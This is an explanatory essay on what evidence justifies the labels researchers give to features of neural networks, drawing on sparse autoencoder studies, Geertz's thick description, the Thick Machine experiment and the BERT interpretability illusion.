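# Standards of Evidence for Assigning Meanings to Neural Network Features

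## What a feature is and what a label claims about it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of trained neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Researchers break a network into small units, called features, and give each one a short description, called a label, such as "coffee", "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". Other people then rely on these labels, as when an engineer watches a "deception" feature for signs of lying. Researchers disagree about what evidence is enough to justify a label, partly because one label can express several different claims.

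### Activations and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents them as numbers that it transforms through a stack of layers. The smallest working part of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation at that token. In their survey of labelling methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form an activation vector. For a layer of 512 neurons, this is a list of 512 numbers that changes from token to token.

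Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. Interpreting the resulting measurements is harder.

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In the older image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and one that responds to a single kind of thing monosemantic.

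The usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. This can work because most properties are absent most of the time. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests rarely occur at the same token, so their directions can overlap with little interference.

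Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give a calculation with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network can predict A's token perfectly, but three tokens are equally likely the rest of the time, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition.

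### Sparse autoencoders

If the network spreads its properties over overlapping patterns of neurons, then the patterns are a better thing to label than the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first in order to find such patterns. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

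x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a vector that is the same for every token. Each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token. The fᵢ are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero at any one token. The SAE's encoder computes the fᵢ from x, and its decoder adds up the directions, weighted by the fᵢ, to reconstruct x. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty weight times the sum of the fᵢ.

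Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, x is (3, 4), and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can write x exactly as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), with strengths that total 7, or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), with a total of 5. The penalty favours the second, so the SAE has one active feature where the network had two active neurons. If Korean text produces (3, 4) in this layer, the dictionary has a feature for Korean text even though no single neuron corresponds to it.

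Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on one with 4,096 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

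SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It takes no account of what a feature means or what its direction does later in the network. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in ignoring these later effects, because they can then serve as an independent check. They took no position on whether networks really are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that the units an SAE finds depend on its training data. In practice, a feature is any neuron, direction or SAE unit that researchers decide to treat as one thing to be explained.

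### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature a number but no name. To name a feature, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the feature's activation at every token, and ranks the passages by activation. The highest-ranked passages are the feature's top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate each feature with excerpts from its top 20 examples.

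Someone then reads the examples and looks for what they have in common. A person can do this for a handful of features, but when there are millions, the reader is nearly always another language model, which receives the passages and writes a short description. Feldhus and Kopf trace the automated version to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 write descriptions for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. The description then goes into a database or a paper beside the feature's number, and after that people mostly refer to the feature by its description.

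Feldhus and Kopf illustrate the step with three fragments about the writer's strongest childhood memories, a deep appreciation for the power of science, and the most rewarding aspects of a career. The resulting label, "Personal experiences or opinions", seems reasonable, but "warm or approving language" would fit about as well, and the fragments alone are not enough to choose between them.

Labels made this way rest only on the feature's activations over samples of text, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a replication of Anthropic's results on an openly available model. A label can be written without examining how the feature affects the model's behaviour. Many pipelines add a scoring step, in which a language model uses the description to predict activations on other passages, but this step also tests only when the feature is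 active.

### Three claims in one label

Suppose a feature carries the label "positive sentiment". A person who reads that label could take it to mean any of the following:

- The feature responds to positive text. It is active on passages that express pleasure or approval, and inactive on others.
- The feature steers. Raising it artificially while the model runs makes the output more positive.
- The model uses the feature. When the model has to judge whether a review is favourable, this feature is part of how it reaches its answer.

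In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for sentiment and hold that each claim requires its own test. They also provide a model small enough to check by hand, adapted from an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024). Its inputs are called A and B, but the arithmetic is the same if A is a glowing review, B is a flat one, and the output is the model's assessment of the review.

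The model's internal state consists of three numbers. The glowing review produces (2, 0, 1) and the flat review produces (0, 0, 0). The verdict is the second number plus the third, so the glowing review scores 1 and the flat one scores 0. The first number tracks the tone of the review, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the verdict, but it is zero for both reviews, so the difference in verdicts comes entirely from the third.

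A feature that reads only the first number is at 2 on the glowing review and at 0 on the flat one, so the label "positive sentiment" predicts its activation perfectly. The feature responds to positive text, but it does not steer the verdict. Raising it to 10 or 100 has no effect because the verdict does not depend on it.

Another feature lies along the diagonal of the first two numbers, in the direction (1, 1, 0) scaled to length one. It too is active on the glowing review and inactive on the flat one. If a researcher copies its value from the glowing review into the flat one, the flat review's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its verdict rises from 0 to 1, the same as the glowing review's. So the feature responds to positive text, and changing it changes the verdict. But without the edit, the glowing review's score comes from the third number, which this feature does not include. The edit took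 a signal from a number that has no effect on the verdict and wrote it into one that is normally inactive, so it changed the verdict through a route the model was not using.

Removing the feature does not expose the problem in this case. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the glowing review leaves (1, −1, 1), and the verdict falls to 0 because the subtraction puts −1 into the idle slot, where it cancels the third number. A researcher who saw the favourable verdict disappear could easily and mistakenly conclude that the model had depended on the feature.

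Lamsiyah and colleagues offer this contrived example as an illustration and don't suggest that every trained SAE behaves this way. In a more ordinary case, raising a feature might make a model write cheerful prose because the feature promotes words like "wonderful", while the model uses other features to classify restaurant reviews. The opposite mistake is also possible. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a network may have several routes to the same answer, so removing a feature it uses can change nothing.

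*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability should adopt the vocabulary of causal inference, and it works through similar gaps for refusal, when a chat model declines a request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the edit has this effect under the conditions tested. According to the paper, neither result shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism. The paper places automatically written descriptions at the bottom of this scale, because a description may predict when a feature activates on new text without confirming anything about the feature's causal role, the job it does in a computation.

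### A criterion for representing a concept

Ronge and colleagues took their standard for when a feature matches a human concept from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. As they report it, a part U of a model represents a concept C if U activates when the input contains instances of C and if manipulating U changes the functional role of C in the model's prediction.

The conditions come from two abilities that people ordinarily expect of anyone who has a concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes these as telling which objects the concept applies to and doing things with it. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen before. Similarly, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it.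 Freiesleben expects real cases to satisfy the conditions only approximately.

The activation condition is the claim that a feature responds. The manipulation condition is less clear and can be read in two ways. Ronge and colleagues require that manipulating the feature change the corresponding concept in the output, which is close to the claim that the feature steers. In Freiesleben's addition example, the model must lose an ability, which is closer to the claim that the model uses the feature. The diagonal feature in the three-number model would seem to pass on either reading, since copying it raises the verdict and removing it eliminates the verdict. The criterion is therefore better treated as a minimum requirement than as proof that the model works the way the label suggests.

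Freiesleben doubts that single units often meet his criterion. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but that the evidence for them in individual units is very weak, because the units often activate only loosely with the concept and do not share its function. His doubts about individual units may not apply to an SAE feature, which is usually a direction across many neurons, but his criterion still does, because he allows a "model part" to be a composition of smaller parts.

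Anthropic's researchers ask for much the same two things. Bricken and colleagues want a description of when a feature is active and an account of its downstream effects that is consistent with that description. Templeton and colleagues try to show, for each of their main examples, that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the feature produces relevant behaviour. Researchers disagree less about which tests matter than about when a feature may be given a label.

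Researchers usually label a feature as soon as they have read its top-activating examples, before trying to predict or change its activations. Is it acceptable to assign the label before these tests? Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpretation into decomposing the network, describing its parts, and validating the descriptions. They insist that a description is a hypothesis until it has been validated, and add that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. But nobody can test whether a feature represents positive sentiment until someone has suggested that it might. Some established disciplines also assign meanings without running experiments. Anthropologists, for example, use thick description, which explains what an act means in its context as well as what was physically done.

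## Thick description and how anthropologists judge an interpretation

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz took the phrase "thick description" from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle and used it for what anthropologists do when they write about people they have studied up close. His book on the subject, *The Interpretation of Cultures*, set the agenda of English-language anthropology for at least two decades, according to a fiftieth-anniversary assessment by Susen (2024).

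### Winks and twitches

Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, retells Ryle's example of two boys who rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A camera trained on the eyelids would record the same movement in both cases.

The winker is communicating. He deliberately sends one person a particular message, using a code they both know, and keeps the rest of the company from noticing. His contracting his eyelids and his winking are a single act, because winking is contracting your eyelids on purpose among people for whom that counts as a secret signal.

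Ryle then adds a third boy, who finds the wink clumsy and imitates it to amuse his friends. His eyelid moves as the other boys' did, but he is making fun of the winker. If he doubts he can mimic the wink well, he may practise at home in front of a mirror. The original winker may also have been faking, to make onlookers suspect a plot where there was none. A thin description of the boy at the mirror is that he is rapidly contracting his right eyelid. A thick description is that he is practising a parody of a friend who faked a wink to fool someone.

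Each addition to the story changes the correct thick description but not the movement. The evidence for a thick description therefore has to come from the surroundings, such as who is watching, what happened earlier and how the people present respond. Some of this evidence is easy to check. A twitch, unlike a wink, would probably continue after the friend left the room, and a parody needs an earlier wink to make fun of.

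### Explication and explanation

Geertz writes that "culture is public because meaning is". Nobody can wink without a shared convention about what counts as winking, so he does not look for the meaning of a wink inside the winker's head. Susen adds that Geertz mainly wants to describe the system of signs that makes winking possible, rather than discover what a particular person intends.

Geertz calls this work explication and contrasts it with an experimental science that looks for laws. He was arguing against a school of anthropologists, often called ethnoscientists, who hoped to write down the rules a stranger could follow to pass for a native. He also saw culture as the context that makes events intelligible, and denied that it is a force that causes them. This matters for comparisons with neural networks because someone who gives a thick description of a wink makes no claim about what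 caused the eyelid to move, whereas people who read the label "deception" on a feature often expect the feature to play a part in causing lies.

One of Geertz's cases is a story an informant told him in Morocco in 1968 about events of 1912. Berbers from a tribe in revolt against the French robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. Under a traditional trade pact, the robbers owed Cohen four or five times the value of his goods. The French had banned such pacts, but a local officer told Cohen he could try to collect at his own risk. Cohen went into rebel territory with an allied sheikh and some armed men, and they seized the tribe's sheep. After long talks, the tribe agreed to pay him 500 of them. When he drove his sheep home, the French took him for a rebel spy, imprisoned him and kept the animals.

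"Armed men drove off a flock" is a thin description of the raid. To Cohen and both tribes, the raid was a recognized step in collecting a debt, but the French officers could not believe that Cohen had simply collected what he was owed. Geertz first separates the Jewish, Berber and French ways of understanding the situation, then shows how the three together produced the confusion. He acknowledges that the story is not raw fact. An informant told it to him more than fifty years after the events, and he describes anthropological data in general as "our own constructions of other people's constructions".

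### Reading a cockfight

*Deep Play* (Geertz, 2005; first published in 1972) interprets cockfights in a Balinese village at much greater length. Geertz and his wife arrived there in 1958, and for about ten days the villagers ignored them. Then the police raided a cockfight and the couple ran away with everyone else, after which the villagers teased them and accepted them. Geertz later saw dozens of fights and collected reliable figures on the main bet for 57 of them.

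The betting puzzled him. The owners of the two birds, each backed by a group of allies, make one large bet in the centre of the ring, always at even money. Spectators make smaller bets around the edge, always at uneven odds, from 10 to 9 up to 2 to 1. The centre bets averaged 85 ringgits at a time when a labourer earned about 3 ringgits a day, and the largest was 500.

Geertz reasoned that nobody would risk a large sum at even money on the weaker bird, so the larger the centre bet, the more evenly matched the birds should be. He compared how often the favourite won:

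| Centre bet | Favourite won | Underdog won |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60 ringgits | 12 | 11 |
| 60 ringgits or less | 21 | 13 |
| Over 100 ringgits | 7 | 7 |
| Under 40 ringgits | 19 | 10 |

He calculated that if the small fights had even odds, favourites would do this well by chance about 8 times in 100 for bets of 60 ringgits or less, and about 5 times in 100 for bets under 40. But his claim is about the difference between large and small fights. Favourites won 52% of the fights above 60 ringgits and 62% of the rest, and with only 57 matches that gap could easily be luck. He has stronger evidence in his reports that the men consciously try to make expensive fights even, and that they will set a stronger bird's spur at a worse angle to handicap it.

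He then asked why men would want to gamble so much on something so close to a coin toss. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the term "deep play" for gambling at stakes so high that it is irrational for both sides, because losing half a fortune hurts more than winning the same amount helps. Geertz's answer is that in the large fights the money stands for status. Much of his support comes from a list of seventeen observations about who bets on what:

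- A man almost never bets against a bird that belongs to his own kin group. If he is sure it will lose, he may not bet at all.
- A man caught between two loyalties tends to wander off for a cup of coffee until the betting is over.
- People who have formally broken off relations bet very heavily against each other.
- The word for betting against one's own side also means "pardon me". Such a bet, in a big fight, is often how two people formally open a feud.

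These details count against the obvious alternative, that the men bet to make money. Such a man would back the better bird, whoever owned it. Geertz did meet such gamblers, mostly at the small fights, and the serious cockfighters looked down on them.

In his last and most ambitious step, Geertz concludes that the cockfight's function is to interpret, since it does not change anyone's rank. He calls it "a story they tell themselves about themselves", from which a Balinese man learns what his culture's ethos and his own private feelings look like when spelled out in public. The villagers agreed with the part about rivalry and status. Almost every Balinese he asked compared cockfighting to playing with fire without getting burned, and they could state most of his seventeen points in roughly his own terms. His claim about what men learn from the fights rests mainly on comparisons with art, such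 as what an audience gets from *Macbeth*, so a reader could accept everything he reports about the betting and still doubt it.

### Appraisal, prediction and diagnosis

Geertz prefers the word "appraisal" for judging a thick description, because he thinks "verification" is too strong a word for so soft a science. For him, the main question about any account is whether it separates winks from twitches, and real winks from imitations. He rejects coherence as the main test, since nothing is as coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. An interpretation also has to stay close to what particular people said and did.

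Geertz criticizes interpreters of dreams, literature and cultures, his own field included, for tending to present their readings as self-validating or, worse, as validated by their own refined sensitivity. He says this is unacceptable in a field that claims to be a science. He sees no reason in principle why a cultural interpretation should be less open to explicit standards than a biological observation or a physical experiment, but he says the terms in which anyone could state those standards barely exist. He describes the work as guessing at meanings, assessing the guesses, and drawing conclusions from the better ones. He doesn't expect it to end in agreement, and he accepts that its claims are "essentially contestable".

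Geertz says that cultural theory is not predictive in the strict sense, and he compares the anthropologist to a doctor. A doctor decides that a patient has measles, or at most that the patient is likely to get it soon. In the same way, an anthropologist starts from acts that seem to mean something and looks for a frame that makes sense of them. Geertz calls this generalizing within cases rather than across them.

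An interpretation must still do more than fit what has already happened. Geertz recalls the peasant who shot holes in a fence and then painted bull's-eyes around them. He admits that a good deal of interpretation works like this, but denies that it has to. The ideas behind an interpretation must keep producing defensible readings of new events, and anthropologists should drop them when they stop being useful. In a footnote he concedes that people seldom disprove such theories outright, and that a theory can stay in circulation long after it has grown strained and empty.

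The comparison with medicine supports a stricter standard than Geertz draws from it. A doctor who diagnoses measles expects a certain rash and course of illness, and perhaps more cases among the patient's unvaccinated contacts. If none of this happens, the diagnosis was probably wrong. A diagnosis can be tested in this way even though prediction may not be its purpose. Similarly, Geertz would have had to give up his claim about kinship and betting if he had seen men regularly bet large sums against their brothers' birds.

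His further reason for not modelling anthropology on the laboratory was that anthropologists in the field can't manipulate conditions as experimenters do. Two societies that differ in the custom a researcher is studying also differ in the rest of their way of life, so comparing them can't isolate the custom's effect.

### The critics

Geertz asks for standards but supplies few, and critics pressed him on this. In 1984 the anthropologist Paul Shankman objected that interpretive anthropology has no criteria for choosing between rival interpretations. Suppose two anthropologists both describe a ritual in rich detail, and one calls it an act of submission while the other calls it an act of mockery. Saying that the better account separates winks from twitches does not help a reader choose between them, because the reader would first have to find out which movements were winks.

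The anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano argued in 1986 that the cockfight essay attributes experiences to the Balinese without evidence that they had them. Some of Geertz's sentences are open to this charge. He says what explains high-stakes betting "for the Balinese", then adds that naturally they do not put it in so many words. *Deeper Play* (2015), a chapter on a Balinese temple ritual, argues that the essay contains very little description of particulars after its first few pages. Geertz says that he will "simply pronounce" his seventeen observations to be facts. He says the supporting examples, statements and numbers are extensive, but he leaves them out to save space, so readers have to trust him.

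Other critics objected that Geertz treats Balinese culture as more uniform than it is. His own footnotes give them some support, since he reports that Balinese women do not fight cocks or even watch. This suggests that the cockfight, which he calls a story the Balinese tell themselves about themselves, is a story told only by some of the men.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more general problem about how interpretation relates to explanation. He held that an interpretation puts what people say or think into words the reader can follow. This can be valuable, but it is evidence for a theory only if the writer also states whose words or thoughts they are interpreting, and on what occasion. To explain a belief or a custom, a researcher needs causes, such as why it spread and has lasted. "Men avoid betting against their kin" meets this standard better than "a story they tell themselves"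 because anyone can say what observation would support the first, while the second doesn't specify who told the story.

### Replies and safeguards

If Geertz is studying the public code rather than anyone's private intentions, as Susen says, he doesn't need testimony about inner experience. This reply to Crapanzano works for much of the essay, since the rules about whose bird to support are a matter of public behaviour, but not for the passages about what men feel and learn at a fight. On Sperber's distinction, Susen holds that interpretation and explanation are better seen as complementary parts of social inquiry than as opposites.

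Anthropologists also have practical safeguards, such as staying in the field for a long time. Geertz worked in Indonesia from 1952 to 1954, again in 1957 and 1958, and again in 1971, and he says that useful findings come from long, participatory and almost obsessively detailed field study. A researcher who lives in a village has to act on an interpretation as well as write it down. Someone who has misunderstood the local equivalent of a wink will eventually respond to it wrongly, and somebody will probably notice.

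Another way to judge an interpretation is to take it back to the people it describes, as Geertz did when he discussed cockfighting with the villagers. Their agreement is evidence but not proof, because informants are also interpreting their own culture, as Geertz points out. They may also have theories of their own or just be polite.

Comparing different kinds of sources helps because they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. For the cockfight, Geertz used betting records, everyday figures of speech, palm-leaf manuscripts of the rules, folk tales and the work of earlier anthropologists. Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had made the attractive suggestion that the Balinese see cocks as detachable penises with a life of their own, but Geertz left it undecided because he said he lacked the material to confirm or refute it.

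None of this gives anthropologists a rule for choosing between two careful readings, so Shankman's objection still has force. But these checks do give them several chances to discover that a reading is wrong.

### The Thick Machine

In *The Thick Machine*, Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022) looked for a role for prediction in this kind of work. They applied Geertz's problem to Facebook, where a user can react to a post with one of five emoji: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". A "haha" is ambiguous, a little like a contracted eyelid, and can express amusement, sarcasm or despair.

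Their data came from public Danish Facebook pages. They looked for posts on which the same person had left both a written comment and an emoji reaction, and kept cases where the post and comment were each at least 50 characters long. This gave them about 700,000 pairs of posts and comments. "Love" was by far the most common reaction, so they deleted pairs at random until each reaction had 35,000. They used 80% of the remaining 175,000 pairs to train a small neural network to predict the reaction from the comment. The network received a weight for each word, based on how often the word occurred in the comment and how rare it was elsewhere. It received no information about word order. It predicted the correct reaction for 51% of the comments it had not seen before, compared with 20% for random guessing.

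The human players were researchers from the team's own laboratory, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users. The team built an arcade machine with emoji buttons and left it on a conference table for five days. It displayed plain text without names, profile pictures or the rest of the discussion, so that the players would have little more context than the network. The players made 188 guesses and got 52% right, though the paper's abstract gives a rounded figure of 51% for both them and the network. With so few guesses, the players' true rate could be about seven percentage points higher or lower, so the result shows only that the two were roughly level.

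The players and the network made some similar mistakes. When the correct answer was "sad", both chose "angry" 22% of the time. The players never confused "love" with "angry", and the network did so in only 2% of cases. The players' accuracy varied much more between reactions. They recognized 82% of the "love" reactions but only 25% of the "wow" reactions, while the network's accuracy ranged from 44% for "wow" to 56% for "sad" and "angry". The players also guessed "love" far too often, and only 37% of those guesses were correct. Munk and colleagues suggest that the players were used to ordinary Facebook, where "love" is much more common than it was in the balanced data.

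An ethnoscientist might try to raise these scores until the machine could pass for a Danish Facebook user. Munk and colleagues argue that this would not produce any rules of culture, because nobody can read such rules off the network's weights. They propose instead to use the machine's errors to choose which comments an ethnographer should examine. A comment's meaning is probably plain when its reaction is easy to predict, but a failed prediction may indicate several layers of meaning.

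Munk and colleagues picked five correct and five incorrect predictions at random to illustrate this. The correct ones are mostly obvious. In one, someone complains that their clubhouse has been burgled again, and the reaction is "angry". The incorrect ones are odder. One person, commenting on an update that a driver had died after a crash, remarked to a friend that it had been pretty bad after all. The network predicted "sad", but the person reacted with "haha". Another person wrote happily about running through piles of autumn leaves and also chose "haha", where the network predicted "love". Munk and colleagues wonder whether the writer felt a bit childish about admitting it.

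In all five failures the user's reaction was "haha", which fits the idea that laughter is especially ambiguous. But the network could also have failed for simpler reasons. It ignored word order and never saw the post, and people sometimes press the wrong button. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that a different classifier might have got some of the five right, which would have removed those comments from the list without making them any less ambiguous. They compared how often the players and the network made each type of mistake, which does not show that both failed on the same comments. Nor did they have independent readers judge whether the failures as a group were more ambiguous than the successes. The experiment provides good support for using failed predictions to decide what to read next, but weaker support for treating them as a measure of ambiguity. Munk and colleagues themselves say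 that the ethnographer still has to do the interpreting.

### What carries over to network features

A feature's activation, like the movement of an eyelid, can be the same in situations that differ in meaning. Suppose a feature is equally active on a swindler's email, a scene in a novel where a husband lies to his wife, and a dictionary entry for "lie". A researcher has to read the surrounding text to work out what the three have in common. This part of thick description applies to features, because each activation occurs in a particular context and people wrote the passages in a language with public meanings. Interpretability teams also do this kind of close reading, usually starting from a feature's top-activating examples.

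But the public meaning belongs to the passages. A wink means something because the winker and his friend share a practice in which it counts as a signal. A feature has no such practice, and being active when we use a certain word does not make it part of ours. When a researcher labels a feature "deception", the concept comes from the researcher's language, and the label leaves open whether the network does anything that corresponds to it.

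A feature also can't be an informant. Geertz could ask villagers whether he had understood them, and they could tell him he was wrong. A researcher can question a chat model, but first needs some reason to think its answers depend on the feature. Without one, nobody can correct a plausible misreading.

Researchers can record and alter a network at will, which no anthropologist can do with a village. They can even rerun a passage with one word changed and everything else the same. Geertz could not repeat a cockfight with the owners' kinship changed, which gave him a practical reason to settle for appraisal. Researchers who label features can run such tests, so they do not have that reason.

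## Reading a feature from the examples that activate it

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that the field should treat what researchers learn by looking closely as evidence in its own right, and keep going back to it. On this view, reading top-activating examples is part of the evidence for a feature's meaning, not just preparation for measurement.

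### The case for looking closely

Many sciences started with observation. People discovered cells by seeing them under a microscope, but it took many decades before anyone could use that discovery to measure things, such as by counting white blood cells in cancer research. Olah and Jermyn point out that most researchers train in mature fields, which have already settled what to measure and how. Those researchers may bring habits that don't suit a field where people still argue about whether "feature" is a useful concept.

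They worry most about reducing results to a single number. They illustrate the problem with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points with the same means, spread and correlation. On a graph, one set is a loose line, another is a smooth curve, and in the other two a single stray point distorts the result. Someone who had only the numbers would think the four sets were alike.

In some interpretability papers, a researcher defines a metric, says it stands for a property of interest, and then measures it carefully, with error bars. That care is wasted unless someone has shown that the metric tracks the property.

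One of their examples comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders. The team replaced the usual penalty on the sum of activation strengths with one based on the tanh function, which levels off near 1, so a very strong activation is penalized hardly more than a fairly strong one. The summary numbers looked promising, and the researchers didn't realize they were misleading until they inspected the features. The essay doesn't explain what was wrong with the features, so the example is better as a warning about metrics than as proof that readers generally catch what metrics miss.

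Olah and Jermyn also argue that researchers in a young field don't yet know which hypotheses to test. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to decide between general relativity and a specific rival theory because they have good reason to think that one of a few theories is right. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and testing the listed sources would not have revealed the omission. Similarly, a test of "song titles" against "questions" as labels for a feature may produce a clear winner even if the feature really responds to quotation marks. A researcher might think of quotation marks only after reading the passages that activate the feature.

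Olah and Jermyn still see a place for metrics, but they expect them to grow out of close inspection and want researchers to be sceptical of them at first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* instead recommends measuring progress by empirical feedback on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problems researchers ultimately want to solve. Olah and Jermyn would presumably ask how anyone knows the stand-in is a good one. But failing at a task can show researchers that their idea is mistaken, and it is less obvious how reading examples would do this.

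### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". Their main safeguard is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations that can't be an artefact of the measurement or have come from another source. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet.

A striking enough result can be good evidence even if it was cherry-picked. Olah and Jermyn's model case is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells. A faulty lens can produce blurs and flares, but not rows of small walled chambers. Hooke could have examined hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them, and the cells would still have been real. Olah and Jermyn's examples from neural networks are DeepDream, a technique that fills photographs with strange, intricate imagery drawn from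 what a network has learned, and the pattern of weights between an image model's curve detectors.

They compare the signal of structure to an informal version of statistical significance. In a significance test, a researcher states a hypothesis in advance and asks whether chance could account for the data. Here the researcher didn't predict the pattern, but rules out chance because the pattern is far too elaborate. They also count it as a good sign when researchers have a principled understanding of what they are looking at, such as knowing that a magnifying glass makes things bigger or that a network computes with its weights.

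Olah and Jermyn are warier of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Some methods produce detailed maps, but most of the detail is the outline of the original photograph. They conclude that the detail is no reason to trust these maps and that anyone who does trust them needs a separate argument or experiment, but not that the maps are worthless. When a result comes from a network and an input together, a researcher has to consider whether either one alone could have produced the pattern.

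A list of top-activating examples would contain plenty of structure even if the feature contributed very little, because people wrote the passages. Suppose a researcher finds that a feature's top 20 passages from a collection of travel guides all describe bridges. That is unlikely to be chance, but the researcher still has to find out how often the guides describe bridges and whether other features produce equally tidy lists.

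Even when the structure in a striking list of examples does come from the feature, several labels may fit it. Hooke was right that the chambers he saw in cork were there, but he called them cells because they reminded him of small rooms, and the name didn't explain what they did.

### An illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google tested how far readers can trust such lists. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron in the model's final layer. They then looked at neuron 221.

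They began with 164,246 questions from Quora. The sentences that activated the neuron most strongly included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reader would naturally label the neuron "song titles", or perhaps "questions about what a song means".

They then kept the model the same and changed the text. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top-activating sentences reported events and began with a date, such as one about an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top-activating sentences had characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list was consistent but suggested a different label.

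A broader label, such as "names", might fit neuron 221, since all nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote mention a person or group by name. But the lists don't show how the neuron responds to the many other sentences that contain names.

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers added a fourth collection, a random sample of English Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences. Two annotators then read and judged sentences in sets of ten. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 neurons), or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it was a top-ten list or a random selection.

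| Sentences in the set | Number examined | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top-ten lists were also stronger, typically covering about seven of the ten sentences, compared with five in the random selections. But a neuron's pattern usually didn't hold in a different collection of text. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

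The large gap between the top-ten lists and the random selections rules out chance as the main explanation for the patterns. But an arbitrary mix of neurons produced them as often as a single neuron did. A reader who saw only the lists for single neurons would have had no reason to suspect this.

The table is based on few lists, especially within each collection. In the novels, both annotators saw a pattern in only three of six lists for neurons and two of six for random directions. The overall difference from random selections is large enough that the small samples don't matter much, but they are too small to rank the collections reliably.

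### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources, one of which is that each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A simple classifier they trained on the 768 numbers could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The four collections therefore sit in different regions of the space that BERT uses to represent sentences, and the top sentences in one region need not resemble those in another.

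For comparison, the northernmost towns in Italy are Alpine, and many of their residents speak German. The northernmost towns in Chile are in a desert. Each group has an obvious theme, but neither theme is part of what "north" means.

This explains why the themes change, but not why there are themes at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes to BERT placing similar sentences close together. As a result, the sentences farthest along almost any direction will be clustered together and resemble one another.

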